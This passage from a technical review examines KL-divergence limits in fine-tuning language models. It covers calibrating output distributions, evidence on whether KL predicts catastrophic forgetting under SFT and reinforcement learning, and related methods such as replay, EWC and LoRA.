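Training also raised a cluster's frequency from 0.1% to 80%, with a divergence from the old model of about 5 nats, close to the unavoidable minimum. For even rarer clusters, training with the relax loss nearly reached the KL-minimal solution in some runs and made no progress in others, depending on whether it happened to draw enough samples from the cluster. Training with the reward loss made no progress in any run. This kind of training can only reinforce outputs that the model produces, so very rare behaviours need either far larger batches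 or examples from elsewhere.

The losses also differ when there are many targets. Smith and colleagues gave the generator up to 1,000 independent features, each present half the time, and set a target of 80% for each. The relax loss removed most of the error for every number of features, although its divergence exceeded the minimum by more as the number of features grew. The reward loss worked well with fewer than ten features, but with more than 30, estimating λ usually became impossible, even from 100,000 samples.

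The 100-feature case shows why. The target requires an average of 80 features per output, but the old model averages 50, and the chance that any one of its outputs has 80 or more is less than one in a billion. A weighted average of 100,000 samples from the old model can't exceed the highest of them, so it will almost certainly fall short of 80. This was not the reward loss's only weakness, because the relax loss still did better when Smith and colleagues supplied the exact λ.

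### Stories about doctors and lawyers

The main language-model experiment used Gemma-2-9B-IT, an instruction-tuned model from Google. When asked for a children's story about a lawyer, the model made the lawyer a woman 18% of the time. Adding an instruction to the prompt to choose men and women with equal probability reduced the imbalance, but a considerable one remained. Smith and colleagues kept this instruction in the prompt and trained the model towards equal numbers of men and women in each of eight professions. Training took about six hours on a single processor and adjusted only a small set of added weights.

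The reward loss did slightly better than Khalifa and colleagues' method, which reduced the imbalance by about 81%. The relax loss reduced it by up to 94%, but moved the model further from the original than their method did. Some of that extra distance is unavoidable, because making the shares more equal requires a larger divergence.

Smith and colleagues report that the symmetrised divergence, D(π‖π0) + D(π0‖π), was below 1.7 nats per story, or less than 0.01 nats per token, even for the model with the weakest restraint. The requested change accounts for part of this. Moving the lawyers from 18% to 50% women requires about 0.49 nats even under the KL-minimal solution, and professions with a more lopsided gender split require more.

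The figure is reassuring, but D(π0‖π) was estimated from the fine-tuned model's stories, which can't reveal a kind of story that the model has stopped writing. D(π0‖π) is good at detecting that loss, so sampling from the original model would have been a better test. A comparison of example stories from before and after training also found no decline in quality. Both checks used the training prompts, so they don't show whether the model changed on other prompts.

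In a test on six other professions, four became significantly more balanced and two became less balanced, although the training included no stories about any of them. All six changes were uncontrolled, including the four that a developer might welcome.

The result also depends on how the feature is defined. Smith and colleagues scored each story 1 for a woman, −1 for a man and 0 if their simple rules couldn't determine the character's sex, and set the target average to 0. If a model's characters are 75% men, 5% women and 20% unclear, the KL-minimal solution is about 33% men, 33% women and 34% unclear. This balances the sexes partly by making more characters ambiguous, and a developer who doesn't want that has to add a target for the share of unclear cases.

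### Proteins and animal faces

Two protein generators, Genie2 and ESM3-open, produce too few structures rich in beta strands, a basic folding pattern in natural proteins. Smith and colleagues used the relax loss with 99 targets that describe how often natural proteins combine different amounts of strand and helix. This reduced the distance from the natural distribution nearly fivefold for Genie2 and twofold for ESM3-open.

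However, both models produced more failed designs, meaning structures that no amino-acid sequence seemed likely to fold into. The calibrated Genie2 failed 14% of the time. Adding more randomness when sampling instead gave more varied structures, but 74% of them failed. The reward loss, which could handle only 15 targets, improved variety less but produced fewer failures in Genie2.

The failure rate could rise even if training reached the KL-minimal solution. That solution produces more strand-rich designs, and the old model's strand-rich designs may already have failed more often than its others.

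The image experiment allows a cleaner comparison. Before fine-tuning, TarFlow, which generates pictures of wild animals, produced lions 36% of the time and foxes and wolves less than 7% of the time combined. Smith and colleagues fine-tuned it to produce six species in equal shares. The total variation distance from equal shares fell from 0.306 to 0.101, but the proportion of pictures showing none of the six species rose from about 0.3% to 8%. Some of these pictures showed cats or dogs, and others blended several animals. The KL-minimal solution would have kept the proportion at about 0.3%, so nearly all of the increase is collateral change caused by imperfect training rather than by the request itself.

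### Matching people and the real world

A half-and-half split is a simple target. In 2026, researchers have also tried to match distributions from surveys and statistics, usually paying less attention to keeping the model close to the original.

In *Controlling Distributional Bias in Multi-Round LLM Generation via KL-Optimized Fine-Tuning*, Jiang, Keleg and colleagues (2026) set target shares for gender, race and sentiment in text about different occupations. They found that neither prompting nor DPO reliably produced these shares. Their method adds "steering tokens" that stand for the possible values, such as male and female. Training matches the probabilities of these tokens to the target shares and teaches the model to write responses that fit the chosen token. Controlling a choice between a few tokens is much easier than controlling a property of the whole text. The method clearly beat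 the alternatives on six datasets.

The KL divergence in the title concerns the steering tokens' probabilities and doesn't by itself keep the responses close to the old model's. The other part of the training, Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, is related to DPO and scores responses against a reference model, so it may somewhat limit how far the responses change. But hitting the target shares is not evidence that the rest of the model's behaviour was preserved.

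In *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models*, Baldelli, Kuriakose and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can learn to follow a requested distribution in general. They trained 12 models, with 0.6 to 27 billion parameters, on prompts asking for one random number from a named mathematical distribution. One version of the training supplied the correct probability of every possible next token, and the other supplied random draws from the distribution. Both versions typically cut the error by a factor of two to four, including on 12 kinds of distribution absent from training.

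The effect extended well beyond numbers. When asked for something like a random city, the trained models spread their probability over 10 to 100 times as many first tokens as before. In this experiment, the researchers hoped for a change outside the training prompts.

They used no KL term towards the old model in their losses. Instead, they froze the original weights and trained a small set of additional ones, which limits the change only indirectly. They checked preservation more broadly than the earlier work did, using five short benchmarks and a measure of how well the models predict text from many domains. Text prediction held up well, but some models got worse at other tasks, especially arithmetic, which a check on text prediction alone would have missed.

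Jo (2026), in *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, trained the small model Llama-3.2 1B Instruct to reproduce the distribution of human answers to two kinds of question. The first kind came from Pew Research Center's opinion surveys. On unseen questions, the average distance from the human answers fell from 0.22 in the original model to 0.13. Training on one topic also reduced the distance on almost every other topic, most of all between topics where opinions are related, such as politics and trust in institutions.

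The second kind of question came from the game show *Family Feud*, in which contestants guess what 100 people said when asked, for example, to name something people read besides books. The model improved less on these open-ended questions, with the average total variation distance on unseen questions falling from about 0.74 to 0.67.

Jo trained without a KL term towards the original model. To test whether other behaviour was preserved, Jo used MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and eight unrelated questions that each model answered 100 times. The opinion training lowered MMLU scores in almost every subject shown, but made no visible difference to free-form answers. The *Family Feud* training raised MMLU scores, but about one story in three now broke off early, and jokes regularly ended before the punchline.

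The jokes probably broke because the model learned to stop early in general. *Family Feud* answers are a few words long, and the training rewarded the model for stopping after them. The fall in MMLU scores after opinion training is harder to explain. Jo suggests that learning to spread probability over the letters A, B, C and D made the model less confident in its answers to other multiple-choice questions.

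Without a comparison run, nobody can tell how much of this a KL term would have prevented. A term computed on the *Family Feud* questions would have partly opposed the training, because the original model rarely gives such short answers. Computing the divergence on requests for jokes and stories would protect them better.

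## Experiments on whether KL predicts forgetting

After training on game-show questions, Jo's model told jokes that stopped before the punchline. This is an example of catastrophic forgetting, in which training on something new damages earlier abilities. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) proposes a law that the larger D(π0‖π) is on the *new* task's prompts, the more the model forgets of everything else. If this is right, a developer can monitor forgetting without testing any of the old abilities, which would make it easier to control.

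Three claims about KL divergence and forgetting need different evidence. The first is that models with a larger divergence forget more, and this correlation is all that comparing finished models can support. The second is that the divergence causes the forgetting, so that the same training method does more damage when its data move the model further from where it started. To test this, researchers have to change the training data and keep the method the same. The third and most practical claim is that lowering the divergence on the new prompts, for example with a penalty, prevents forgetting, which requires training with and without the penalty to test.

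### Reinforcement learning compared with SFT

Shenfeld and colleagues found the law by comparing training methods. They fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct, a small instruction-tuned model, on mathematics, chemistry questions and calling software tools. In a fourth experiment, they trained OpenVLA 7B, a model that controls a robot arm, to pick up a can in a simulator.

The reinforcement learning runs used a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, with no KL penalty. The language tasks used group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which samples a group of answers to each prompt, then makes those that score above the group's average more probable and the rest less probable. SFT used the same prompts with correct answers from other sources, such as DeepSeek R1 for mathematics and GPT-4o for chemistry.

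The researchers measured forgetting by testing the language models on six benchmarks unrelated to the training task, including general knowledge, instruction following and programming, and by testing the robot on opening and closing drawers. Settings such as the learning rate affect both how much a model learns and how much it forgets, so they trained dozens of models and compared the best trade-offs each method achieved.

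Reinforcement learning raised accuracy on the new task while leaving scores on old tasks almost unchanged. SFT matched that accuracy only when the model lost much of its old ability. The difference was largest in mathematics, where even small gains from SFT came with a steep loss on other tasks. SFT on the 7B and 14B Qwen models had the same trade-off on the chemistry task.

This comparison can't separate the effect of the method from the effect of the answers, because the SFT answers came from other models. It also doesn't involve KL.

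### How closely forgetting follows KL

Training a language model hundreds of times takes a lot of compute, so Shenfeld and colleagues looked for an explanation in a much smaller network. They first trained it to identify clothing in 500 pictures and to label 500 handwritten digits with any digit of the same parity. For a picture of a 4, the network could answer 0, 2, 4, 6 or 8, and the training labels were chosen at random from these. Many output distributions therefore solve the task perfectly, just as many wordings can answer a question.

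They then trained the network further on digits alone and measured how much worse it got at classifying clothing. Reinforcement learning rewarded any answer of the right parity. One version of SFT labelled every even digit 0 and every odd digit 1, and another used 0 and 4 for the even digits and 1 and 5 for the odd ones. Varying the learning rate and including checkpoints from partway through training gave about 500 networks per method.

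On the digits, forgetting plotted against D(π0‖π) fell along one curve for networks from all the methods. A quadratic fit had an R² of 0.96, so it accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting. For the language models, the same kind of fit had an R² of 0.71.

Some correlation between KL divergence and forgetting is expected, because longer or more aggressive training increases both. But such training also changes the network's weights more, and the size of that change was a much worse predictor of forgetting.

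| Measure of change in the digit experiment | R² |
|---|---|
| D(π0‖π) | 0.96 |
| D(π‖π0) | 0.93 |
| Total variation between outputs | 0.80 |
| Weight change, weighted by importance to the clothing task | 0.58 |
| Weight change, spectral norm | 0.58 |
| Euclidean distance between outputs | 0.56 |
| Change in internal activations, Euclidean | 0.55 |
| Change in internal activations, sum of absolute values | 0.52 |
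| Weight change, sum of absolute values | 0.34 |

Shenfeld and colleagues call D(π0‖π) the only consistent and accurate predictor of forgetting. The table supports KL over the other kinds of measure, but the gap between KL's two directions is small. Shenfeld and colleagues also rejected the idea that reinforcement learning forgets less because it changes fewer weights. It only appeared to change fewer because a low-precision number format rounded small changes to zero. With a more precise format, every method changed weights throughout the network, and performance stayed the same.

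The correlation is weaker elsewhere. Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026), in *Retaining by Doing*, trained Llama and Qwen models on instruction following, general knowledge or an arithmetic puzzle, and tested each one on the tasks it hadn't trained on, including two safety tests. They compared GRPO with two kinds of SFT. One used correct answers from a much larger Llama model, and the other, "Self-SFT", used correct answers that the model itself had produced before training. For the two smallest models they estimated D(π0‖π) from 100 prompts per task. Its correlation with forgetting was 0.52, so a straight line would account for only about 27% of the variation. These are half of their results:

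| Model and new task | Training | D(π0‖π) | Points lost on other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B, general knowledge | Self-SFT | 39.3 | 34.6 |
| | SFT | 48.4 | 28.9 |
| | GRPO | 4.1 | 0.3 |
| Qwen 1.5B, general knowledge | Self-SFT | 3.0 | 14.0 |
| | SFT | 9.2 | 11.9 |
| | GRPO | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Llama 1B, arithmetic puzzle | Self-SFT | 796.7 | 25.3 |
| | SFT | 1,254.7 | 24.2 |
| | GRPO | 70.6 | −0.6 |

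GRPO had the smallest divergence and forgot the least in all six combinations of model and task. But KL predicted poorly which kind of SFT would cause more forgetting, since in four of the six combinations the SFT model with the larger divergence forgot less. KL also predicted forgetting poorly across tasks, as Llama lost nothing at a divergence of 70.6 while Qwen lost 14 points at 3.0. Differences in answer length could explain some of the gap between tasks, but not why the SFT model with the larger divergence forgot less on the same task.

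Padmanabhan, Gul and Goyal (2026), in *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities*, even found negative correlations between KL and forgetting. They taught models new facts from documents, some invented news and others biomedical. Their main method, context distillation, trains a model to predict a sentence without seeing the start of the document, by matching a copy that has the start in its prompt. They compared this with several kinds of SFT and measured the KL per token on the training documents.

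On the news documents, the correlation between KL and lost ability ranged from 0.22 to 0.54 across two models and two tests. On the biomedical documents, it was −0.54, −0.55 and −0.40 in three cases and 0.39 in the fourth. Each correlation was calculated from only six models, so it would have to exceed about 0.81 in either direction to be significant at the usual 5% level, and none of the eight is statistically significant. Padmanabhan and colleagues acknowledge the small sample. Biomedical training also caused less forgetting in general, which left less for KL to predict.

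Their other findings suggest why KL alone might not be enough to predict forgetting. SFT mostly damaged instruction following, mathematics and programming, the skills that the models had gained after pretraining. The correlation between a skill's improvement after pretraining and its later decline under SFT was at least 0.83 for three of the four models and 0.56 for the fourth. Two models with the same KL could therefore lose very different amounts on a given benchmark, depending on whether fine-tuning undid some of their earlier post-training.

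### Training on the KL-minimal labels

In the digit experiment, Shenfeld and colleagues also tested whether changing the divergence changes the forgetting. They built labels that were always correct but otherwise as close as possible to the old network's answers, which means conditioning the old network's probabilities on the right parity. (Their printed formula minimises D(π0‖q), which is infinite for any labels that are always correct, but this conditioned distribution is what it amounts to.)

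Suppose that, given a 4, the old network assigns a probability of 18% to each even digit and 2% to each odd digit. The KL-minimal label distribution q is then uniform over the five even digits, and its divergence from the old network, D(q‖π0), is 0.11 nats. Labelling every even digit as 0 is just as correct but has a divergence of 1.71 nats.

SFT on the KL-minimal labels gave the best trade-off, better than reinforcement learning's. This makes sense if forgetting depends on the divergence, because reinforcement learning only tends towards the nearest solution, using noisy samples, while SFT on these labels trains the model directly towards it. In another test, Shenfeld and colleagues used SFT to train a student network on the outputs of a teacher that had learned by reinforcement learning. The amounts the student learned and forgot were both close to the teacher's.

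These two tests are the best evidence for a causal claim, because they keep the method fixed at SFT and change only the labels. They show that, in this small network, forgetting depends on the distribution the network is trained toward, not on whether the algorithm is reinforcement learning or SFT. They don't isolate KL as the property of the labels that matters, because labels that resemble the old network's answers also have other effects, such as producing smaller updates.

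The change in digit outputs can't directly damage the clothing task, because the change and the damage are both effects of the same change in the weights. How well KL on the new prompts predicts forgetting could therefore vary with the network and the pair of tasks, depending on K in Ren and Sutherland's formula, which measures how similarly two outputs depend on the weights. Shenfeld and colleagues found that training steps with a larger KL change on the digits were more closely aligned with the direction that harms clothing recognition, but they say they have no mechanism to explain this.

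The nearest equivalent in a language model is Chen and colleagues' Self-SFT, which trains on correct answers sampled from the old model. These answers therefore roughly follow the KL-minimal distribution. Yet Self-SFT often caused as much forgetting as SFT on another model's answers.

The KL values in the table above suggest that the trained models ended up far from the distribution their labels came from. If a model raised its accuracy from 40% to 99% and otherwise kept the relative probabilities of its answers, D(π0‖π) would be 2.1 nats. For Llama 1B on general knowledge it was 39.3, so nearly all of it must be collateral change. A likely cause is that the model fitted a few fixed answers per prompt too closely, which is much easier with long texts than with ten possible digits. A lower learning rate reduced forgetting, but the models then learned less, even with more passes through the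 data.

This is consistent with the proposed law, since a large divergence came with heavy forgetting. But it means that a developer can't get a KL-minimal model just by collecting KL-minimal training data.

### Why reinforcement learning stays close

GRPO differs from SFT in two ways that might keep the trained model close to the original. It trains on the current model's own answers, and it pushes down the probability of wrong ones. Shenfeld and colleagues tested these differences separately on the chemistry task, using two other methods that each had only one of them. One method sampled answers from the current model and trained only on the correct ones. It behaved much like GRPO, with a small divergence and little forgetting. The other trained on fixed sets of correct and incorrect answers from other models, and it behaved much like SFT. Learning from wrong answers therefore can't explain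 the difference between GRPO and SFT, at least on this task.

Their theorem tries to explain why on-policy training has this effect. With rewards of 0 and 1, they describe each update in two steps:

q_t = the distribution with perfect reward that has the smallest D(q‖π_t)

π_{t+1} = the model the network can represent that has the smallest D(q_t‖π)

As with rejection sampling, q_t is the current model conditioned on a correct answer. The second step is SFT on samples from q_t. According to the theorem, repeating the two steps leads to the perfect-reward model with the smallest D(π‖π0), even though the objective contains no KL penalty. The "razor" of the title is this bias of reinforcement learning toward the solution closest to the starting model.

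The proof assumes that the set of possible answers is finite and that the models form an exponential family, in which the log-probabilities are linear in the weights apart from a normalising term. It also assumes that every model gives every answer a nonzero probability and that at least one model has perfect reward. Finally, it assumes that each SFT step is exact, or that the errors add up to a finite total over training.

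Shenfeld and colleagues acknowledge that neural networks are not in general exponential families. Even if they were, a model that gives every answer some probability would give some to wrong answers, so it couldn't have perfect reward. The theorem can therefore only describe a limit that training approaches. The condition on errors is also too weak to guarantee that training converges to the KL-minimal solution. In the earlier example, a model gives answers A, B and C probabilities of 60%, 20% and 20%, and only C is wrong, so the KL-minimal solution is 75% A and 25% B. If an error in the first step makes the probabilities 40%, 40% and 20%, and every later step is exact, the total error is finite, about 0.35 nats, but training converges to 50% A and 50% B.

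Real policy gradient training takes small steps instead of solving the SFT problem exactly each time, which causes the drift towards common answers that Sinha and colleagues identified. In this example, the model ends up at 90% A, 9% B and 1% C, while the KL-minimal distribution with the same success rate is 74% A, 25% B and 1% C.

| Outcome for A, B, C | How it arises | D(π‖π0) in nats |
|---|---|---|
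| 74%, 25%, 1% | KL-minimal | 0.18 |
| 90%, 9%, 1% | Plain policy gradient | 0.26 |
| 100%, 0%, 0% | SFT with A as the only label | 0.51 |
| 0%, 100%, 0% | SFT with B as the only label | 1.61 |

The theorem's conclusion is therefore too strong for ordinary policy gradient training, but the comparison with SFT still holds. Reinforcement learning can start only from answers the model already gives, while SFT can move the model towards any correct answer, however improbable.

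### The effect of on-policy data

Chen and colleagues also attribute reduced forgetting to on-policy data, but they don't rely on KL to explain it. To rule out GRPO's scaling of each answer's reward against its group as the cause, they ran REINFORCE, a classical algorithm without that scaling. On the arithmetic puzzle, Llama 8B gained 7.5 points with REINFORCE and 60.4 with GRPO, and neither run reduced its average score on the other tasks. With SFT, it gained 25.5 points on the puzzle but lost 36.4 on the other tasks. Its win rate in a test of ordinary conversation was 41.6% before training, zero after the same SFT and 42.0% after GRPO. On-policy training didn't always prevent forgetting, since Llama lost 7.7 points on other tasks when trained on instruction following with REINFORCE.

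Their most useful result for developers is that the training data don't have to be perfectly up to date. They generated new answers at the start of each pass through the prompts, kept the correct ones and trained on them with ordinary SFT. This matched or beat standard SFT's accuracy on the new task, with little or no forgetting. Self-SFT, which sampled only once before training, caused a great deal of forgetting. The two procedures differ mainly in how often they refresh the data, so this is good evidence that refreshing helps. It doesn't test the KL law, because refreshing may help for some reason other than a smaller divergence.

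The result seems odd at first because SFT minimises the mode-covering direction of the KL divergence, while reinforcement learning with a KL penalty minimises the mode-seeking direction, which should make it easier to drop old behaviour. Chen and colleagues studied this with one bell curve for the old behaviour and another for the new task. A model with a single bell curve had to leave the old behaviour to reach the new task, and minimising the mode-seeking direction caused slightly more forgetting. When the model had two bell curves, one already on the old behaviour, minimising the mode-seeking direction moved only the other curve, while SFT took probability away from the old behaviour. Minimising the mode-seeking direction also caused forgetting when the new task was far enough from both of the model's curves.

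Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training*, turn this picture into theorems. Let β be the share of a model's outputs that belong to the old behaviour. When the old and new outputs don't overlap, SFT on new data alone minimises

log [1/(1 − β)] + D(p_new‖q_new)

where q_new is the model's version of the new behaviour. The first term grows with β, so the best β is zero, even if the model represents the old behaviour perfectly. Nothing in the training data gives the model a reason to keep it.

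For reinforcement learning, they take a target in which the old behaviour keeps a share α. The part of D(π‖target) that depends on the shares is

β · log(β/α) + (1 − β) · log [(1 − β)/(1 − α)]

which is smallest at β = α. When the two behaviours overlap a little, training on the new one can also distort the old one, but they prove that this effect shrinks exponentially as the two move apart.

The main difference is that reinforcement learning's target includes the old behaviour and SFT's doesn't. With the same mixed target, the KL in the other direction, D(target‖π), would also be smallest at β = α. The theory explains why training on new data alone is dangerous, but not why reinforcement learning *without* a KL penalty forgot so little, because that training has no such target. The theory also leaves out prompts. Users decide which questions to ask, so a language model that learns chemistry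 doesn't have to answer fewer history questions.

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found in *Denser ≠ Better* that on-policy data can't be the whole explanation either. They used self-distillation policy optimisation (SDPO), in which the model answers a prompt itself, so the data is on-policy. Training then adjusts the model's probabilities at each token to match those of a copy that has extra information, such as a correct solution.

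Wang and colleagues trained models on mathematics, science, tool use and coding in turn. After the mathematics stage, the SDPO model solved 56% of competition problems, compared with 45% for GRPO and 33% for the original model. By the end of training, its mathematics score had fallen to 34%, and its tool-use score was 10%, down from 49% for the original model. The GRPO model finished above the original in every category. With a version of SDPO that kept updating the copy during training, scores fell to near zero after the third stage.

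They explain this with a result of the same form as the Pythagorean identity. For a given success rate, a model that matches the informed copy diverges from the original by the KL-minimal amount plus its divergence from the KL-minimal solution. For instance, the copy may favour a particular layout or line of reasoning when others would have been just as successful. Inferring extra forgetting from this extra divergence assumes Shenfeld and colleagues' law, so the result isn't further evidence for that law. The experiment does show that training on the model's own answers isn't enough.

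### Penalising KL on the new prompts

If lowering KL on the new prompts prevents forgetting, an explicit KL penalty should reduce it. Chen and colleagues ran GRPO with β = 0.05 and with no penalty, and found similar trade-offs between learning and forgetting, except when Llama models were trained on instruction following. They conclude that the penalty isn't what makes GRPO robust. But GRPO forgot little without the penalty, so there was little forgetting for it to prevent.

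SFT on new documents leaves more room for improvement. Padmanabhan and colleagues added a KL penalty to the SFT loss, and their results for the news documents are below.

| Model | New-fact score, without and with penalty | Points lost in mathematics | Points lost in instruction following |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 44.6, 37.4 | 13.4, 1.1 | 8.3, 2.6 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 40.9, 40.1 | 25.4, 22.3 | 14.9, 10.9 |
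| Llama 3.1 8B | 35.1, 33.7 | 6.2, 4.8 | 17.1, 20.4 |
| Qwen3 8B | 35.4, 30.8 | 7.8, 9.4 | 10.0, 7.7 |

The penalty nearly eliminated forgetting in the smallest model, which also learned noticeably less. In the other models, it reduced forgetting a little or made it worse. The experiment used only one penalty weight, so a stronger penalty might have prevented more forgetting, though it would probably have reduced learning further. Still, the experiment directly tested whether the penalty prevents forgetting, and the results are too uneven to support a general rule.

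Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, argue that earlier work made reinforcement learning look less prone to forgetting than it is. If a benchmark is older than the model, the model may have seen similar material in pretraining, which makes the skill harder to lose. They therefore built a sequence of five tasks from recent datasets, covering medical images, navigation, mathematics, puzzles and financial charts, and trained vision-language models on it. The table gives the average accuracy over the five tasks, measured right after training on each task and again after the whole sequence.

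| Model | Training | Right after each task | At the end | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL 4B | SFT | 62.8% | 40.3% | 22.5 |
| | GRPO | 59.3% | 48.5% | 10.9 |
| | GRPO with KL penalty | 58.7% | 52.2% | 6.5 |
| Qwen3-VL 2B | SFT | 57.5% | 35.3% | 22.2 |
| | GRPO | 55.9% | 44.3% | 11.6 |
| | GRPO with KL penalty | 48.8% | 42.3% | 6.5 |

Reinforcement learning clearly did cause forgetting, though only about half as much as SFT. In Luo and colleagues' results, a KL penalty on the current task reduced forgetting by around 40% in both models, although they conclude that it fails to reduce forgetting and holds back learning. In the larger model, the penalty had almost no effect on learning and raised the final score. With the penalty, the smaller model initially learned 7 points less and finished slightly worse, and it may have forgotten less partly because it had learned less.

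They also say *RL's Razor* credits part of reinforcement learning's robustness to the KL penalty, but that paper's main experiments had no such penalty. Comparing runs with and without a penalty therefore tests whether the penalty adds further protection, not whether Shenfeld and colleagues are right about why reinforcement learning forgets less. Whether it adds protection seems to depend on the model and the task.

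### Measuring KL on the old task's prompts

Luo and colleagues mainly object that the penalty uses the wrong prompts, because a model can be identical to its predecessor on the new task and still be completely different on an old one. The effect on an old task depends on how far the model has moved on that task's own prompts, and they can prove a guarantee using that measure.

Let π_old be the model before the latest training and π the model after it. Let d be the average divergence per token, D(π_old‖π), on the old task's prompts and on answers sampled from π_old. If answers have at most H tokens and the best and worst rewards differ by B, the average reward on the old task can change by at most

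B · √(H · d / 2)

This is Pinsker's inequality applied to whole answers, whose divergence is at most H · d on average.

With answers of 500 tokens and rewards from 0 to 1, a divergence of 0.0001 nats per token guarantees that the average reward changes by no more than 0.16. At 0.004 nats per token, the limit reaches 1, which is already the largest change possible. Although a small divergence on the old prompts prevents forgetting, a large one doesn't necessarily cause it, since the model may have found different answers that are just as good.

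The same argument gives no guarantee for KL on new prompts. This KL may still be a useful warning sign when the new and old tasks depend on the weights in similar ways, which could be why it predicted forgetting so well for digits and clothing in one small network. Shenfeld and colleagues measured KL on the new task partly because nobody can list all the old tasks of a general-purpose model.

Luo and colleagues measured the divergence on old prompts for two training methods. Their own method, which restrains the weights that moved most during earlier tasks, led to much smaller divergence and much less forgetting. This fits the bound, but restraining weights could also protect old abilities in other ways.

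One result from the digit experiment fits less well. Luo and colleagues show that, for small changes, D(π_old‖π) on the old prompts is approximately half the squared change in the weights, scaled by Fisher information, which measures the weights' importance to the old task. A similar measure that Shenfeld and colleagues computed on the clothing task predicted forgetting with an R² of only 0.58. The changes may have been too large for the approximation to hold. Shenfeld and colleagues don't list the KL divergence on the clothing pictures among their predictors. Calculating it would have been easy in such a small experiment, and would have shown whether it predicts forgetting better than the divergence on the digits.

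## Experiments comparing KL with other ways to limit change

Long before chat models existed, researchers developed methods meant to teach a neural network something new without damaging what it had already learned. Most are still in use. Some keep training on old data or keep the weights close to their old values, instead of preserving the old outputs, and several are KL penalties in another form.

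### Replay and matching old outputs

Replay mixes old training data with the new. Supervised training on text from a distribution p_old minimises D(p_old‖π), so replay keeps the model close to the old *data*, which isn't the same as keeping it close to the old model. Belcak, Heinrich and colleagues (2025), in *Minifinetuning*, warn that replaying pretraining text can disrupt the changes that later training made to a model. Many developers also have no access to the original data.

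Pretraining-gradient mixing is replay during reinforcement learning. Long Ouyang and colleagues used it in 2022 to train InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. They added a constant times the average of log π(x) over pretraining text to the usual KL-penalised reward. Reinforcement learning had lowered the model's scores on some reading tests, and the mixing reversed much of the drop. Raising the KL coefficient β instead lowered the reward a lot and never fully restored two of the scores. The KL penalty applied only to the prompts used in reinforcement learning, which covered far less than the pretraining text.

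Learning without forgetting, which Zhizhong Li and Derek Hoiem introduced in 2016, needs no old data. The developer records the old model's output probabilities on the *new* task's inputs, then penalises the new model for departing from them. The penalty, −Σ π0 · log π, equals D(π0‖π) plus a constant, so it has the same effect as a KL penalty. Li and Hoiem worked with image classifiers that had a separate set of outputs for each task, so a network could keep its old answers about a picture while learning new ones. A language model has only one set of outputs, so on the new prompts, learning the new answer conflicts directly with keeping the old one.

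### Elastic weight consolidation as an approximate KL penalty

Elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which James Kirkpatrick and colleagues introduced in 2017, restrains the weights. It adds the penalty

(c/2) · Σ F_i · (θ_i − θ0_i)²

where θ0_i is the old value of weight i and c sets the overall strength. F_i is the average squared slope of log π with respect to that weight, measured on the old task. Weights that hardly affect the old task can move freely.

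This approximates a KL penalty to second order. Let δ be the change in all the weights. Near the old weights,

log π(x) ≈ log π0(x) + δ·g(x) + ½ · δᵀH(x)δ

where g is the gradient of log π and H its matrix of second derivatives, both at the old weights. D(π0‖π) is the average of log π0(x) − log π(x) over the old model's outputs, so

D(π0‖π) ≈ −δ·E[g] − ½ · δᵀE[H]δ

Probabilities always add up to one. Differentiating that total once gives E[g] = 0, so the first term vanishes. Differentiating it twice gives E[H] = −E[ggᵀ]. The matrix F = E[ggᵀ] is the Fisher information, and therefore

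D(π0‖π) ≈ ½ · δᵀFδ

The same formula approximates D(π‖π0), because the two directions of KL differ only in third-order and higher terms. EWC simplifies further by keeping only the diagonal of F, one number per weight.

We can test how good the approximation is on the model that replies in French 10% of the time. If a single weight equals the log-odds of French, then F = 0.1 · 0.9 = 0.09.

| French goes from 10% to | EWC's estimate | D(π0‖π) | D(π‖π0) |
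|---|---|---|---|
| 12% | 0.0019 | 0.0020 | 0.0021 |
| 50% | 0.22 | 0.37 | 0.51 |
| One in a million | 6.07 | 1.06 | 0.11 |

The estimate is accurate only for small changes. Dropping the off-diagonal terms adds another error. If the log-odds were the sum of two weights, raising one by 1 and lowering the other by 1 would leave every output unchanged, but EWC would count the change as 0.09 nats.

EWC summarises the old task with one number per weight, so the developer can discard the old prompts and still penalise an approximate KL divergence on them. In Shenfeld and colleagues' digit experiment, though, weight changes predicted forgetting much less well than KL did.

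### Small adapters and steering

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which Edward Hu and colleagues introduced in 2021, freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them, called an adapter. A weight matrix W becomes W + s · BA, where s is a fixed scale, B is tall and narrow, and A is short and wide. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and a rank of 32, LoRA trains about 262,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. Removing the adapter restores the original model exactly.

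LoRA restricts the weight update BA to low rank but does not limit its size. Dan Biderman and colleagues reported in 2024 that LoRA learned less than full fine-tuning and also forgot less. This may hold in many cases, but Belcak and colleagues point out that LoRA does not guarantee that any old knowledge survives.

Steering at generation time leaves the weights unchanged. A developer can add instructions to the prompt, add a vector to the model's internal activations, or adjust the next-token probabilities. Turning the steering off immediately restores the original behaviour, but while it is on, the output distribution can be far from the KL-minimal solution.

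Suppose a reply starts with word A or word B, each half of the time, and a banned word follows A in 90% of cases and B in 10%. Blocking the banned word when it comes up leaves A and B at 50% each, and D(π‖π0) is 1.20 nats, largely because every reply that starts with A must now continue in a way the original model rarely used. The KL-minimal solution conditions on the whole reply being free of the banned word, so it starts with A only 10% of the time, and its divergence is 0.69 nats.

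### Correcting the training targets

Belcak and colleagues designed minifinetuning for developers with little data and no access to the pretraining text. Ordinary SFT tells the model that the next token in the training text should have had a probability of 100%. Minifinetuning asks for less. It takes the old model's prediction, scales it down, and gives the freed probability to the correct token, so that this token leads the old favourite by a margin m:

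target = (1 − a) · π0 + a · (all probability on the correct token)

a = (p_top − p_correct + m) / (1 + p_top − p_correct)

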